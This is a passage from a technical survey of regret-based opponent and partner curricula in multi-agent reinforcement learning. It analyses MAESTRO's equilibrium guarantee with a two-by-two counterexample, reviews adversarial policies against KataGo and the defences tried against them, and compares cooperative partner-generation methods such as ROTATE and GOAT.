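for any $\delta > 0$, however small. With ten actions the bound is close to 0.32. Bob achieves this by continually extending the time for which Alice must commit to an action before his behaviour settles. The theorem is about the worst possible partner for each algorithm and doesn't imply that ordinary partners are this difficult. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that a partner adapts rationally towards the shared goal.

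Liu and colleagues instead restrict the opponent's memory. They prove that, in the worst case, repeated policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the opponent has perfect recall or if the comparison policy can change freely from round to round. For example, an opponent in a coin-guessing game can always show the side that the student is less likely to guess, so the student loses at least 50 of 100 rounds on average. A comparison policy chosen afterwards would guess every coin correctly, but the student could never have learned to do so.

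Their positive results cover different opponents depending on the algorithm. One algorithm has a guarantee only for opponents whose moves depend very little on history. In a two-player game, even a completely different history must not change the probability of any move by more than about 14%. Tit-for-tat fails this test because it copies the other player's last move. Another algorithm allows opponents that have a fixed memory length, sometimes act at random and change their strategy slowly, such as a tit-for-tat player that makes occasional mistakes.

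That algorithm has to treat every possible recent history as a separate situation. With two actions per player and a memory of three rounds, there are 64 possible histories. With five actions per player and a memory of ten steps, there are about 95 trillion, not counting the variations in the map that the curriculum introduces.

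## When high scores come from weak opponents

Even an accurate, up-to-date regret score can misdirect training. Regret increases in the same way whether the student fails to punish a weak opponent's blunder or suffers an avoidable defeat by a strong one. A curriculum that ranks opponents by regret can therefore teach the student to punish mistakes that competent opponents never make, and the student may get worse against them.

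### A game in which regret favours gambling

In this small zero-sum game, the student either plays safe or gambles, and the opponent either plays solidly or blunders. The table gives the student's return. The game and the calculations are not from the MAESTRO paper.

| | Opponent plays solidly | Opponent blunders |
|---|---|---|
| Student plays safe | 0 | 1 |
| Student gambles | −1 | 10 |

The opponent does better with solid play whatever the student does, and the student's best reply to solid play is to play safe. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore safe play against solid play, and the game's equilibrium value is 0.

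Against the solid opponent, playing safe has a regret of 0 and gambling has a regret of 1. Against the blunderer, the best response earns 10, so playing safe has a regret of 9 and gambling has none. A student that gambles with probability $q$ has a regret of $q$ against the solid opponent and $9(1-q)$ against the blunderer. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

$$q = 9(1-q), \quad\text{so}\quad q = 0.9.$$

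The minimax-regret student therefore gambles in nine games out of ten. It averages 9.1 against the blunderer and −0.9 against the solid opponent, where playing safe would have scored 0.

The teacher can bring this about even if it rarely shows the blunderer. If the blunderer appears with probability $b$, playing safe earns $b$ on average and gambling earns $10b - (1-b) = 11b - 1$. The two are equal at $b = 0.1$. If the blunderer appeared more often, the student would always gamble and have no regret against it, so the teacher would switch to the solid opponent. If it appeared less often, the student would always play safe, and the teacher would switch back. In the only equilibrium, the teacher picks the blunderer 10% of the time and the student gambles 90% of the time.

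A bigger prize for punishing the blunder makes this worse. The table replaces the 10 with other values.

| Return for punishing the blunder | How often the student gambles | How often the teacher shows the blunderer | Student's return against solid play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | −0.50 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | −0.90 |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | −0.99 |

Minimax regret does limit how far the student's earnings can fall below the equilibrium value $v(\theta)$. A best response always earns at least $v(\theta)$, so a student whose regret never exceeds $R^*$ earns at least $v(\theta) - R^*$ against any opponent. But in this game $R^*$ is 0.9, and the student loses exactly that much to the solid opponent. The limit is useful only if the student can get close to zero regret against every opponent in the population, including the weak ones.

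### MAESTRO's guarantee and its missing assumption

Samvelyan and colleagues give two guarantees for MAESTRO in two-player zero-sum games. Both assume that training has reached an equilibrium in which the student earns as much reward as it can on the pairs it gets and the teacher picks the pairs with the highest regret.

Theorem 1 concerns a modified game in which the co-player knows the environment's free parameters from the start, such as the whole map in laser tag, while the student has only its usual observations. According to the theorem, the student plays its part in a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* of this game, over a distribution of environments that maximises regret. This is a Nash equilibrium for players with private information, in which each player's policy is the best on average, given what that player knows. In fully observable games, the co-player's extra knowledge makes no difference,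 so by Corollary 1 the student plays a Nash equilibrium in every environment that the teacher still uses.

The two-by-two game has only one environment, so the co-player has no extra information, and both results imply that the student plays safe. But at the equilibrium between teacher and student, the student gambles in 90% of games, so neither result holds as stated if the teacher can choose the blunderer.

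The last step of the proof is flawed. A Nash equilibrium requires each side to play a best response to the other. The student does, because its policy maximises its return against the co-players it faces. The proof also treats the teacher's choice of co-player as a best response to the student, but the teacher maximises regret, whereas a best response would minimise the student's return. Regret can also be high because a co-player is so weak that the best possible player would earn a lot against it. In the example, the best response to the gambling student is solid play, which holds the student to −0.9, but the teacher's mixture of opponents lets it earn 0.1 on average.

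The problem does not depend on simultaneous moves. Suppose the opponent sees the student's choice before replying, and the teacher can pick any rule for the opponent's replies. The student should still play safe, but the minimax-regret student gambles five times out of six.

The step is valid if the teacher may choose only co-players that are best responses to the student. In the example, that leaves only solid play, so the student learns to play safe. The guarantee also holds if all the opponents are equally exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors with three opponents that each repeat one move, a best response earns 1 against any of them. Maximising regret therefore means minimising the student's return, and the student learns to play each move a third of the time, which is the correct strategy.

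Samvelyan and colleagues informally make an assumption of this kind. They treat each co-player as effectively omniscient because it has evolved for maximal performance against the student in the environments paired with it. In their introduction, they also promise equilibrium play against "every rational agent", which would exclude the blunderer. But their theorem doesn't include this condition, and their minimax-regret objective ranges over all co-player policies.

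The algorithm doesn't enforce the condition either, because MAESTRO's frozen co-players never train against the current student. A copy of the student from early in training may well blunder, and a later copy isn't guaranteed to be a best response to its successors.

Samvelyan's thesis, which appeared online in December 2025, repeats the theorem, corollary, assumption and proof unchanged. It also defends regret as an objective, on the grounds that minimising the worst regret makes an agent perform reasonably well even in the least favourable conditions. That is a good argument when the hardest conditions are difficult mazes. But in the two-by-two game, the least favourable condition is a competent opponent, and the minimax-regret student does worse against it than a student that always plays safe.

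If MAESTRO's rule for choosing co-players used exact regret values, it would lead to the same gambling. While the student plays safe, its regret is highest against the blunderer, so the rule picks the blunderer for most games. Once the student gambles more than 90% of the time, the rule favours the solid opponent, and the student moves back towards safe play until the rule switches back to the blunderer.

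If the curriculum uses estimated regret, the student may never start to gamble. Maximum Monte Carlo estimates regret by subtracting the student's predicted return from the highest return it has achieved. A student that has only played safe has never earned more than 1 against the blunderer, so if it correctly predicts a return of 1, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is 9. After one successful gamble, the estimate rises to 9. A single exploratory move can therefore determine whether the curriculum selects the weak opponent.

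### Weighting opponents by win rate

Prioritised fictitious self-play, which ranks opponents by the student's win rate $x$, avoids the problem in the two-by-two game. A student that plays safe always beats the blunderer, though only by 1 point. The "hard" weighting $(1-x)^p$ and the learnability formula $x(1-x)$ are both zero when $x = 1$, so either would drop the blunderer, and the student would keep playing safe.

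These weightings still keep some weak opponents. The table shows four that most players would beat. In the last two rows, a win is worth 1 and any other result is worth 0, and a best response would always win.

| Weak opponent | Win rate $x$ | $1-x$ | $(1-x)^2$ | $x(1-x)$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always loses, and the student gets the most it can | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always loses, but the student misses the big prize | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
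| Wins half its games against this student | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Nearly always beats this student | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

If all wins count the same and every opponent is beatable, the hard weighting with $p = 1$ equals regret. The two differ when the size of a win matters, as in the second row, or when an opponent is unbeatable.

The last row shows a problem with $x(1-x)$. An opponent that loses to most players but nearly always beats this student exploits a specific weakness, and the student urgently needs to practise against it. Suppose nine other opponents each win half their games against the student. The opponent in the last row gets about 18% of the games under $1-x$, 29% under $(1-x)^2$ and 1% under $x(1-x)$. The $x(1-x)$ weighting avoids hopeless games, but it also avoids games against opponents that exploit a correctable mistake, because the student's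 win rate is low in both cases.

Neither weighting can select an opponent that isn't in the population, so a student can beat every opponent it trained with and still lose to a player unlike any of them.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

The clearest evidence comes from Go. KataGo, an open-source program far stronger than any human professional, learned by playing against itself. To choose a move, it combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches.

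*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) trained a program, the *adversary*, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

A new adversary loses almost every game against KataGo and learns little from the losses, so its training also needed a curriculum. It first played early versions of KataGo. Whenever its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

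The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's compute. It tricked KataGo into ending games while behind on points. Once a hand-written rule stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

A second adversary, trained against the patched version of KataGo, lures it into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. This adversary was trained with about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and it also beat the unpatched version.

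| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures have margins of error of more than 10 percentage points, but the overall result is not in doubt. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

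The adversary beats KataGo but is weak enough to lose to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Wang and colleagues note an earlier argument that such cycles should become rare in games like Go as players get better. Their result shows that at least one still exists at superhuman strength.

Self-play can't reveal such a weakness if both copies share it and neither exploits it. If the players alternate colours, the equilibrium win rate is 50% by symmetry. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo therefore means that its exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

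Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Wang and colleagues also report that Timbers and colleagues separately trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-play program. The opponent won 90% of games when the copy didn't search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits.

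### Attempts to defend the Go programs

Adding the known attack to KataGo's training data gave it only temporary protection. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the second adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

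*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others on later networks. In one of the other two, KataGo and an adversary took turns training for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

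| Defence | Against adversaries used in training | Against newly trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play from attack positions | Never loses to the original adversary | One wins 91% (512 visits, December 2023 network), another 56% (65,536 visits, May 2024 network) |
| Nine alternating rounds | Loses a few percent of games | One wins 81% (512 visits), another 42% (65,536 visits) |
| Vision transformer | No adversaries in training | The same kind of attack still works |

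The adversary that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the compute that went into the defended program. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one. A human would see only slight differences between them and find them no harder to defend against, but the programs did not apply what they had learned from one variation to the next. The adversary that won 91% of games found an unrelated weakness.

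The nine-round experiment is the most relevant to curricula because its training population included opponents that exposed the weakness. The final program beat all the earlier adversaries, so testing it against saved opponents would have made the weakness look fixed.

With the convolutional design ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause, because playing an identical opponent does little to make a program explore. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on elimination, and the nine-round program remained vulnerable even though almost a fifth of its games were against adversaries. How these networks generalise from examples may matter as much as the choice of opponents. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a defence that lets a Go program withstand newly trained adversaries.

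These experiments also aren't evidence against choosing opponents by regret, since KataGo did not train that way. KataGo would have very high regret against a player that beats it but loses to amateurs, so a regret-based curriculum would choose that player immediately if it were in the population. Here, high regret against a weak opponent is useful because the student loses to it. In the two-by-two game, the student already beats the blunderer, and learning to win by more makes it lose games against the solid opponent.

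### When it is right to exploit weak play

A defender of regret could reply that many real opponents are weak. A poker program that never exploits its opponents' mistakes wins less than it could. In the two-by-two game, gambling earns more on average than playing safe whenever more than 10% of opponents blunder. If 20% do, gambling earns 1.2 per game and playing safe earns 0.2.

This is a good reason to train against weak opponents if the designer knows roughly how common they will be. But the teacher's 10% depends only on the payoffs, so it would be the same even if the student never met a blunderer after training.

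*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a method that makes the tradeoff explicit. The method takes a model of how the opponent is likely to play and a number $p$ between 0 and 1, then solves a modified game. With probability $p$ the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise it is free to play as well as it can. The player doesn't know which case applies. The player's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a *restricted Nash response*.

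At $p = 0$ this is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ it is a best response to the model. Values in between give strategies that exploit the expected mistakes while limiting the losses if the opponent doesn't make them.

In the two-by-two game, the free opponent always plays solidly, so a student that expects a blunderer plays safe if $p$ is below 0.1 and gambles if $p$ is above 0.1. The method becomes more useful when the student has more options. Suppose a third move, the *probe*, earns 6 against the blunderer and loses only 0.1 to the solid opponent.

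| $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Return against the blunderer | Return against solid play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Play safe | 1 | 0 |
| 0.02 to 0.18 | Probe | 6 | −0.1 |
| Above 0.18 | Gamble | 10 | −1 |

A student could also limit its loss to 0.1 by gambling one time in ten and otherwise playing safe, but it would then earn only 1.9 against the blunderer instead of 6. The minimax-regret student probes only about 20% of the time and gambles the rest, so it loses about 0.82 per game to the solid opponent.

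In poker, restricted Nash responses have a similar advantage over simple mixing. In tests on two-player Texas hold'em, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling found them substantially more robust than best responses, while still exploiting the opponent's expected habit. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling compared them with mixtures of an equilibrium strategy and a best response. Mixing trades winnings against risk linearly, and restricted Nash responses gave a much better tradeoff.

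The method depends on a reasonable model of the opponent. Johanson and Bowling address the case where data on past play are inaccurate or incomplete.

A curriculum could imitate this approach without solving the modified game. With probability $p$, it would draw an opponent from the kinds of weak player the student is likely to meet. Otherwise, it would use an opponent that is training to beat the student. AlphaStar's league included opponents of the second type, though in a smaller share of games. The designer would have to choose $p$, which would make it a stated assumption about future opponents instead of a side effect of the payoffs.

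### Tests that separate exploitation from robust play

A student's average return can rise because the student is becoming more robust or only because it is getting better at exploiting weak opponents. To find out which, a developer can test the student against held-out opponents, which took no part in training, and against a new opponent trained to beat it. The table gives the results in the two-by-two game for a student that always plays safe and for the minimax-regret student. Half of the held-out opponents are blunderers.

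| Test | Always plays safe | Gambles 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average against held-out opponents | 0.5 | 4.1 |
| Worst result against a held-out opponent | 0 | −0.9 |
| Against a new opponent trained to beat the student | 0 | −0.9 |

The average makes the gambler look far better, so held-out results are more informative when they include the score against each opponent as well as the average. The held-out group also has to include strong players that learned differently from the student, because opponents trained in similar ways, like those in MAESTRO's tournaments, may all have the same weakness.

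Even a varied group of held-out opponents may not include one that can exploit the student's weakness. The second test is to freeze the student, train a new opponent to beat it and measure how often that opponent wins. For some games, a program can calculate the best response to a fixed strategy exactly, but the conventional method has to go through the entire game tree (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011, *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*). In Go or laser tag, training an opponent is the practical substitute.

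A new opponent may beat the student simply because it is a better player, so a win alone doesn't prove that the student has a specific flaw. Wang and colleagues therefore track the compute that the attack needs and look for a cycle, in which the new opponent beats the student but loses to a baseline player that the student beats. Such a cycle shows that the new opponent has found a specific weakness.

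When environments vary, the new opponent's average win rate can hide a weakness that appears on only a few maps. Suppose the opponent always wins on one map in 20 and wins half its games on the others. Its overall win rate is 52.5%, which is hard to distinguish from 50% even after several hundred games. Results for each map would reveal the problem. Training a separate opponent on each map would too, but it would take much more compute.

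The test requires an opponent that gains when the student loses. In a cooperative task, a partner trained to lower the student's return would also lower its own reward. It could do so by sabotaging the task, and the resulting return may not reflect the student's skill at all.

If the new opponent fails to win, the student may still be exploitable, because the opponent's win rate is only a lower limit on what a best response could achieve, and a training run can get stuck. This happened in the nine-round Go experiment, where three adversaries did relatively badly against the versions of KataGo they had trained to beat. Those versions seemed more robust than the others until the final adversary, which had trained for longer, beat them too. A negative result is more convincing when it comes from several training runs with different starting points and a reported compute budget for each.

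## Partners who cannot or will not cooperate

When reward is shared, a low return can be due to the environment, the partner or the student. Suppose the most that any pair of cooks can earn in any kitchen is 200 points per game. In one narrow kitchen, the best pair earns 160. With a slow partner in that kitchen, the best response earns 100 and the student earns 40. The student is 160 points short of 200, of which 40 are due to the kitchen, 60 to the partner and 60 to the student's own play. Training the student can recover only the last 60.

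Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, call this last part *cooperative regret*. (They are not the group that attacked KataGo.) Their subject is *ad hoc teamwork*, in which an agent has to cooperate with partners it has never met. For a partner $c$ and a state $s$ from which play starts, cooperative regret is

$$CR(c, s) = V(\text{best response};\ c, s) - V(\text{student};\ c, s).$$

When $s$ is the start of a game, this is ordinary regret applied to a shared reward. $s$ can also be a state in the middle of a game, which matters for detecting sabotage.

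### How three scores rank difficult partners

In this invented example, a pair earns 1 if it delivers a soup in time and 0 otherwise, so the student's average return equals its success rate.

| Partner | Best response's return | Student's return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent: stands in the only doorway | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Willing, with a routine the student half knows | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
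| Saboteur: cooks with its training mate, blocks everyone else | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Willing, with a routine the student doesn't know | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Helps in a random half of games | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

A curriculum that minimises return selects the partner in the doorway, with whom even a perfect cook would deliver almost nothing. One that maximises regret does not select that partner, but it ranks the saboteur joint first. Learnability, the score that Rutherford and colleagues favour, ranks the half-familiar partner above both. But it is highest for the partner that helps at random, as with the random rock-paper-scissors player.

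The saboteur and the willing partner with an unknown routine produce identical whole-game returns, so no score based on those returns can distinguish them. The only difference is that after the student's first mistake, a better cook could take over and still deliver the soup with the willing partner, but not with the saboteur.

### How a partner learns to sabotage

To measure regret, a method can train each new partner together with a *mate*, a second agent that learns to be the partner's best response. The partner's reward is high if it does well with the mate and the student does badly with it. Sabotage can then develop in a few steps:

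1. The partner and the mate learn a routine that works, such as always carrying onions clockwise.
2. The student doesn't know the routine and soon moves differently. This leads to a state that the partner never reaches with its mate.
3. In such states, the partner gains nothing by cooperating. It can only raise regret by lowering the student's return, so it learns to block the pots.
4. The partner and mate may also develop a *handshake*, an opening move that has no use in cooking but identifies the mate. Anyone who omits it is a stranger.
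5. After one wrong move, the student earns almost nothing whatever it does. Its rewards no longer distinguish good cooking from bad, so it can't improve.

The student could reduce its regret by learning the handshake, but this would not help it with other partners, and the next saboteur could require a different handshake.

Wang and colleagues built a small game to study this behaviour. Two players choose H, T or S in each of up to five rounds. The pair earns 1 if both choose H or both choose T, and 0 if one chooses H and the other T. If either player chooses S, for sabotage, the pair earns −1 and the game ends.

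Suppose the student always plays T. The table compares a willing partner that always plays H with a saboteur that plays H until it sees a T and then plays S. The comparison is not from the paper.

| | Willing partner | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible return from the start | 5 | 5 |
| Student's return from the start | 0 | −1 |
| Regret from the start | 5 | 6 |
| Best possible return after one mismatch | 4 | −1 |
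| Regret after one mismatch | 4 | 0 |

Regret measured from the start is 6 with the saboteur and 5 with the willing partner, so it ranks the saboteur higher. Adding a bonus for competence doesn't change this ranking if the bonus depends only on the best possible return from the start, because both partners get the same bonus. After one mismatch, however, the best player could still earn 4 with the willing partner but only −1 with the saboteur.

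### ROTATE's objective

ROTATE therefore also measures regret and competence in the states that a game passes through. Let $p_{XP}$ be the distribution of states that the partner visits with the student (*cross-play*), and let $p_{SP}$ be the distribution of states that it visits with its mate. Wang and colleagues call play with the mate *self-play*, although the mate is a separate agent here. The partner trains to maximise

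$$J(c) = 2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim U}[CR(c,s)] + \lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{XP}}[V(\text{best response};\ c,s)] + \lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p_{SP}}[V(\text{best response};\ c,s)],$$

where $U$ draws a state from either distribution with equal probability. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which are zero or more, reward the partner for being someone with whom a good player could succeed.

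Written out, the objective has four parts, each with its own kind of interaction. The mate approximates the best response.

| Who reaches state $s$ with the partner | Who continues from there | Weight of the return | Effect on the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mate | Mate (self-play) | $1+\lambda_2$ | It learns a routine that works |
| Student | Student (cross-play) | $-1$ | It favours routines that the student handles badly |
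| Student | Mate (cross-play continued by self-play) | $1+\lambda_1$ | It stays helpful after the student's mistakes |
| Mate | Student (self-play continued by cross-play) | $-1$ | It has less reason to use a handshake |

A handshake helps a saboteur only if the partner cooperates with anyone who has passed it. In the last row, the student takes over after the mate has given the signal. If the partner then cooperated unconditionally, the student would do well and the partner's score would drop.

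To collect the mixed interactions, ROTATE either restarts the simulator from a stored state or replaces one player with another mid-game. Partners choose their actions from the current state alone, so they can continue without a memory of earlier moves.

In the H-T-S example, if every visited state counts equally, the willing partner scores $6 + 3\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2$ and the saboteur scores $6.8 + 2\lambda_1 + 3\lambda_2$. With both weights at zero, the saboteur still scores higher, so measuring regret in more states is not enough by itself to rank the willing partner first. The willing partner scores higher once $\lambda_1$ exceeds 0.8. Changing $\lambda_2$ does not affect the ranking because both partners play equally well with their mates.

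Experiments in the same game show a similar pattern. With $\lambda_1 = 3$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, the trained partners never chose sabotage. With $\lambda_1 = 0$ and $\lambda_2 = 5$, they still chose it with an average probability of 0.08. When Wang and colleagues measured regret and competence only from the start of the game, the average was 0.21 even with a competence weight of 5. With no competence reward, partners trained on regret measured from the start of the game chose sabotage almost every time in more than a third of the game's 341 non-final states.

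Wang and colleagues also prove a minimum level of competence for any partner that maximises $J$. Write $\Lambda = \lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. The average return that a best response could earn with the partner is at least

$$\frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R_{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R_{\min}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest average return that any partner achieves with its best response, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest that any partner achieves with the student. Both averages are taken over the states of both kinds of play, in proportions that depend on the weights. If $R_{\max}$ is 100 and $R_{\min}$ is 0, the guaranteed minimum is 50 when both weights are 1 and 80 when both are 4. The guarantee applies to an average, so a partner can still be useless in a few states. The guarantee holds only if training finds the true maximum.

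The full method alternates between two phases. It first freezes the student and trains a new partner and mate from scratch. It then adds the partner to a store and trains the student with partners drawn uniformly from it. Without the store, the student did worse in five of the six test tasks, probably because it forgot earlier partners' routines.

### Results with unfamiliar partners

The six tasks were Level-Based Foraging, in which two agents collect apples on a grid, and five kitchen layouts from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes and earn 20 points for each one they deliver. ROTATE generates partners for a given task but doesn't choose the layout.

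On each task, Wang and colleagues tested each student with 9 to 13 partners it had not trained with. The partners were all software agents. Some were trained by reinforcement learning with different random seeds and reward settings, some came from a method called BRDiv, and others followed hand-written rules. All methods had the same number of training steps, and the results are averages over six training runs.

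The baselines differ mainly in how they create partners:

- **Minimax Return** trains partners to minimise the student's return.
- **PAIRED**, adapted from the maze method, trains partners to maximise regret from the start of the game.
- **FCP** (Fictitious Co-Play) trains partners in separate runs with different random seeds.
- **BRDiv** looks for partners that require different best responses.
- **CoMeDi** looks for partners that cooperate badly with one another, but also rewards cooperation from states that arise in a mixture of self-play and cross-play.
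- **COLE** keeps generating partners by a method based on game theory.

The table gives the percentage of food collected in foraging and the average score in Overcooked.

| Method | Foraging | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | **89.5** | **175.1** | 251.7 | **83.2** | **115.5** | **107.0** |
| CoMeDi | 85.8 | 145.2 | 168.3 | 71.7 | 111.6 | 103.5 |
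| COLE | 82.5 | 127.1 | 172.7 | 50.0 | 101.6 | 77.7 |
| FCP | 77.9 | 129.0 | 181.6 | 72.1 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| BRDiv | 77.2 | 100.3 | 175.0 | 44.8 | 66.8 | 87.2 |
| PAIRED | 63.8 | 85.8 | 186.2 | 75.3 | 101.6 | 50.5 |
| Minimax Return | 19.0 | 107.9 | **258.6** | 64.6 | 77.9 | 36.3 |

ROTATE came first in five tasks. In Cramped Room, it led CoMeDi by about one and a half dishes per game. In Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, its lead was small, and it is unclear from the estimates whether a randomly chosen ROTATE run would beat a randomly chosen CoMeDi run.

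The exception, Asymmetric Advantages, is a kitchen where each cook has everything needed to work alone. Practising with useless partners is good preparation there, because a student that ignores its partner can still do well. In foraging and Forced Coordination, where success depends on cooperation, Minimax Return came last by a wide margin.

ROTATE's students still did badly with some partners. In Cramped Room, the student earned only 34% of the estimated best-response return with its most difficult partner, although this was the highest worst-case figure of any method in that kitchen.

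In another test, the partners were programs trained to imitate recorded human players. ROTATE had the highest average on two of the five layouts, and no baseline was significantly better on any of the other three. CoMeDi was slightly ahead of ROTATE in Cramped Room and Counter Circuit but far behind in Asymmetric Advantages. These programs can reproduce habits from the recordings, but they don't show how a person would react to an unfamiliar student, so a study with live players would be stronger evidence.

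The advantage of measuring competence throughout the game is less clear in these tasks than in the H-T-S game. When Wang and colleagues measured both regret and competence only from the start of the game, rewarding competence improved results on most tasks and narrowed the gap to ROTATE on four of the six. A general reward for competence may prevent much of the harm in ordinary kitchens, even though it leaves an incentive for sabotage.

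Wang and colleagues also looked for handshakes among the finished partners by making their teammates act partly at random. If cooperation depended on a precise signal, a little randomness should have caused a sudden drop in the return. In Counter Circuit, the average return fell gradually, from 140.6 with no random actions to 136.0 with 20% and 102.3 with 50%. They identified seven recognisable routines in Counter Circuit, including passing onions over the counter and working independently. In foraging, two of the 30 partners ended up doing nothing, so the objective didn't guarantee competence in practice.

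Training each partner and mate from scratch takes a lot of compute, and the regret estimates are less accurate if the mate hasn't finished learning. In Asymmetric Advantages, the estimates stayed below zero after the eighth round.

### Partners from a generative model

ROTATE lets the adversary learn any behaviour and changes its reward. GOAT, the method Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) present in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, instead restricts the behaviours available to the adversary. It first trains a generative model on recorded games between cooperative agents. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner's behaviour. GOAT then freezes the model's weights and lets the adversary choose only the numbers, with a penalty for choices far from the usual range.

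Using only recordings of cooperation should make a saboteur hard to produce, but it doesn't exclude incompetent partners. An adversary rewarded for minimising the student's return found partners that stood still in a corner. When rewarded for regret instead, it found a wider variety of partners, and the resulting student did better with a program that imitated human players.

GOAT estimates regret by comparing the student with a copy of the partner:

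$$\widehat{R}(c) = V(c, c) - V(\text{student}, c).$$

Pairing a partner with a copy of itself avoids training a mate for it, but a copy may be a poor partner for a specialist. Suppose a partner only passes onions over the counter. A good receiver would earn 100 with it, the student earns 40, and two copies earn 0 because neither fills the pots. True regret is 100 − 40 = 60, but GOAT's estimate is 0 − 40 = −40. The adversary would therefore avoid this partner, although the student could learn something useful from it.

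Unlike the ROTATE tests, GOAT's evaluation included live human partners. Forty people recruited online each played six rounds of Overcooked, one with GOAT's student and one with each of five baselines. In a kitchen where players could make tomato or onion soup, GOAT scored 38% higher than GAMMA, the previous best method, which samples partners from a similar generative model but without an adversary. In Counter Circuit, GOAT was not significantly better than GAMMA or the method that supplied the training partners. Chaudhary and colleagues think all three were close to the best possible score there.

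The 38% difference is more informative than its significance tests. One reported p-value is about $10^{-180}$, which is implausibly small for a comparison with at most 40 rounds per agent. The test may have treated many measurements from the same game as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Players also found GOAT's student about as frustrating as the baselines, despite its higher score.

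### Selecting from a fixed population

A third approach starts with a finished population of partners and adjusts how often the student trains with each one. RACCOON (Regret-based Adaptive Curricula for Cooperation), which Erlebach and Cook presented at a 2024 workshop, bases this frequency on regret. Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) credit it in their slides as the source of the cooperative regret objective. *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists it among the methods that select training partners from a population by a score.

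Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, look for the worst-case probability distribution over a population. They treat training as a game in which the student chooses a policy $\pi$ and an imaginary opponent, "nature", chooses a distribution $\beta$ over *scenarios*. Each scenario specifies how many players are copies of the student and which policies control the others. The aim is

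$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\beta}\ \sum_{\sigma}\beta(\sigma)\,U(\pi,\sigma),$$

where $U(\pi,\sigma)$ is the average return of the student's copies in scenario $\sigma$. If the policy solves this problem exactly, its expected return under any other distribution over the same scenarios is at least as high as under the worst one. Training with all partners equally often gives no such guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover partners outside the population.

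Villin and colleagues also consider worst-case regret. The choice between return and regret matters when some partners are useless. In one invented example, a student must go left or right before it can see where its partner is waiting.

| Partner | Return if the student goes left | Return if the student goes right |
|---|---|---|
| A waits on the left | 1 | 0 |
| B waits on the right | 0 | 1 |
| C does nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 |

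If nature minimises return, it can always choose C and limit the student's return to 0.1, so the student has little reason to prepare for A or B. Any policy that goes each way at least 10% of the time is optimal, even one that goes left nine times in ten and usually fails with B. If nature maximises regret, C becomes irrelevant because the student has no regret with it. The best policy then goes each way half the time and has a regret of 0.5 with both A and B.

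Villin and colleagues recommend the return version when results below some threshold are unacceptable, as in surgery, where a bad outcome is just as bad whether or not a better assistant could have prevented it.

In this example, training can't remove the regret that comes from not knowing the partner, as in Loftin and Oliehoek's game with Alice and Bob. Suppose the population also includes D, with whom the student has a regret of 0.4 that practice could remove. A rule that always picks the partner with the highest regret would never choose D. Wang and colleagues raise this objection to methods that select the worst case from a fixed population, such as RACCOON and Villin's method, and ROTATE draws stored partners uniformly for this reason. Setting a minimum probability for every partner, as MAESTRO does, would at least give D some games.

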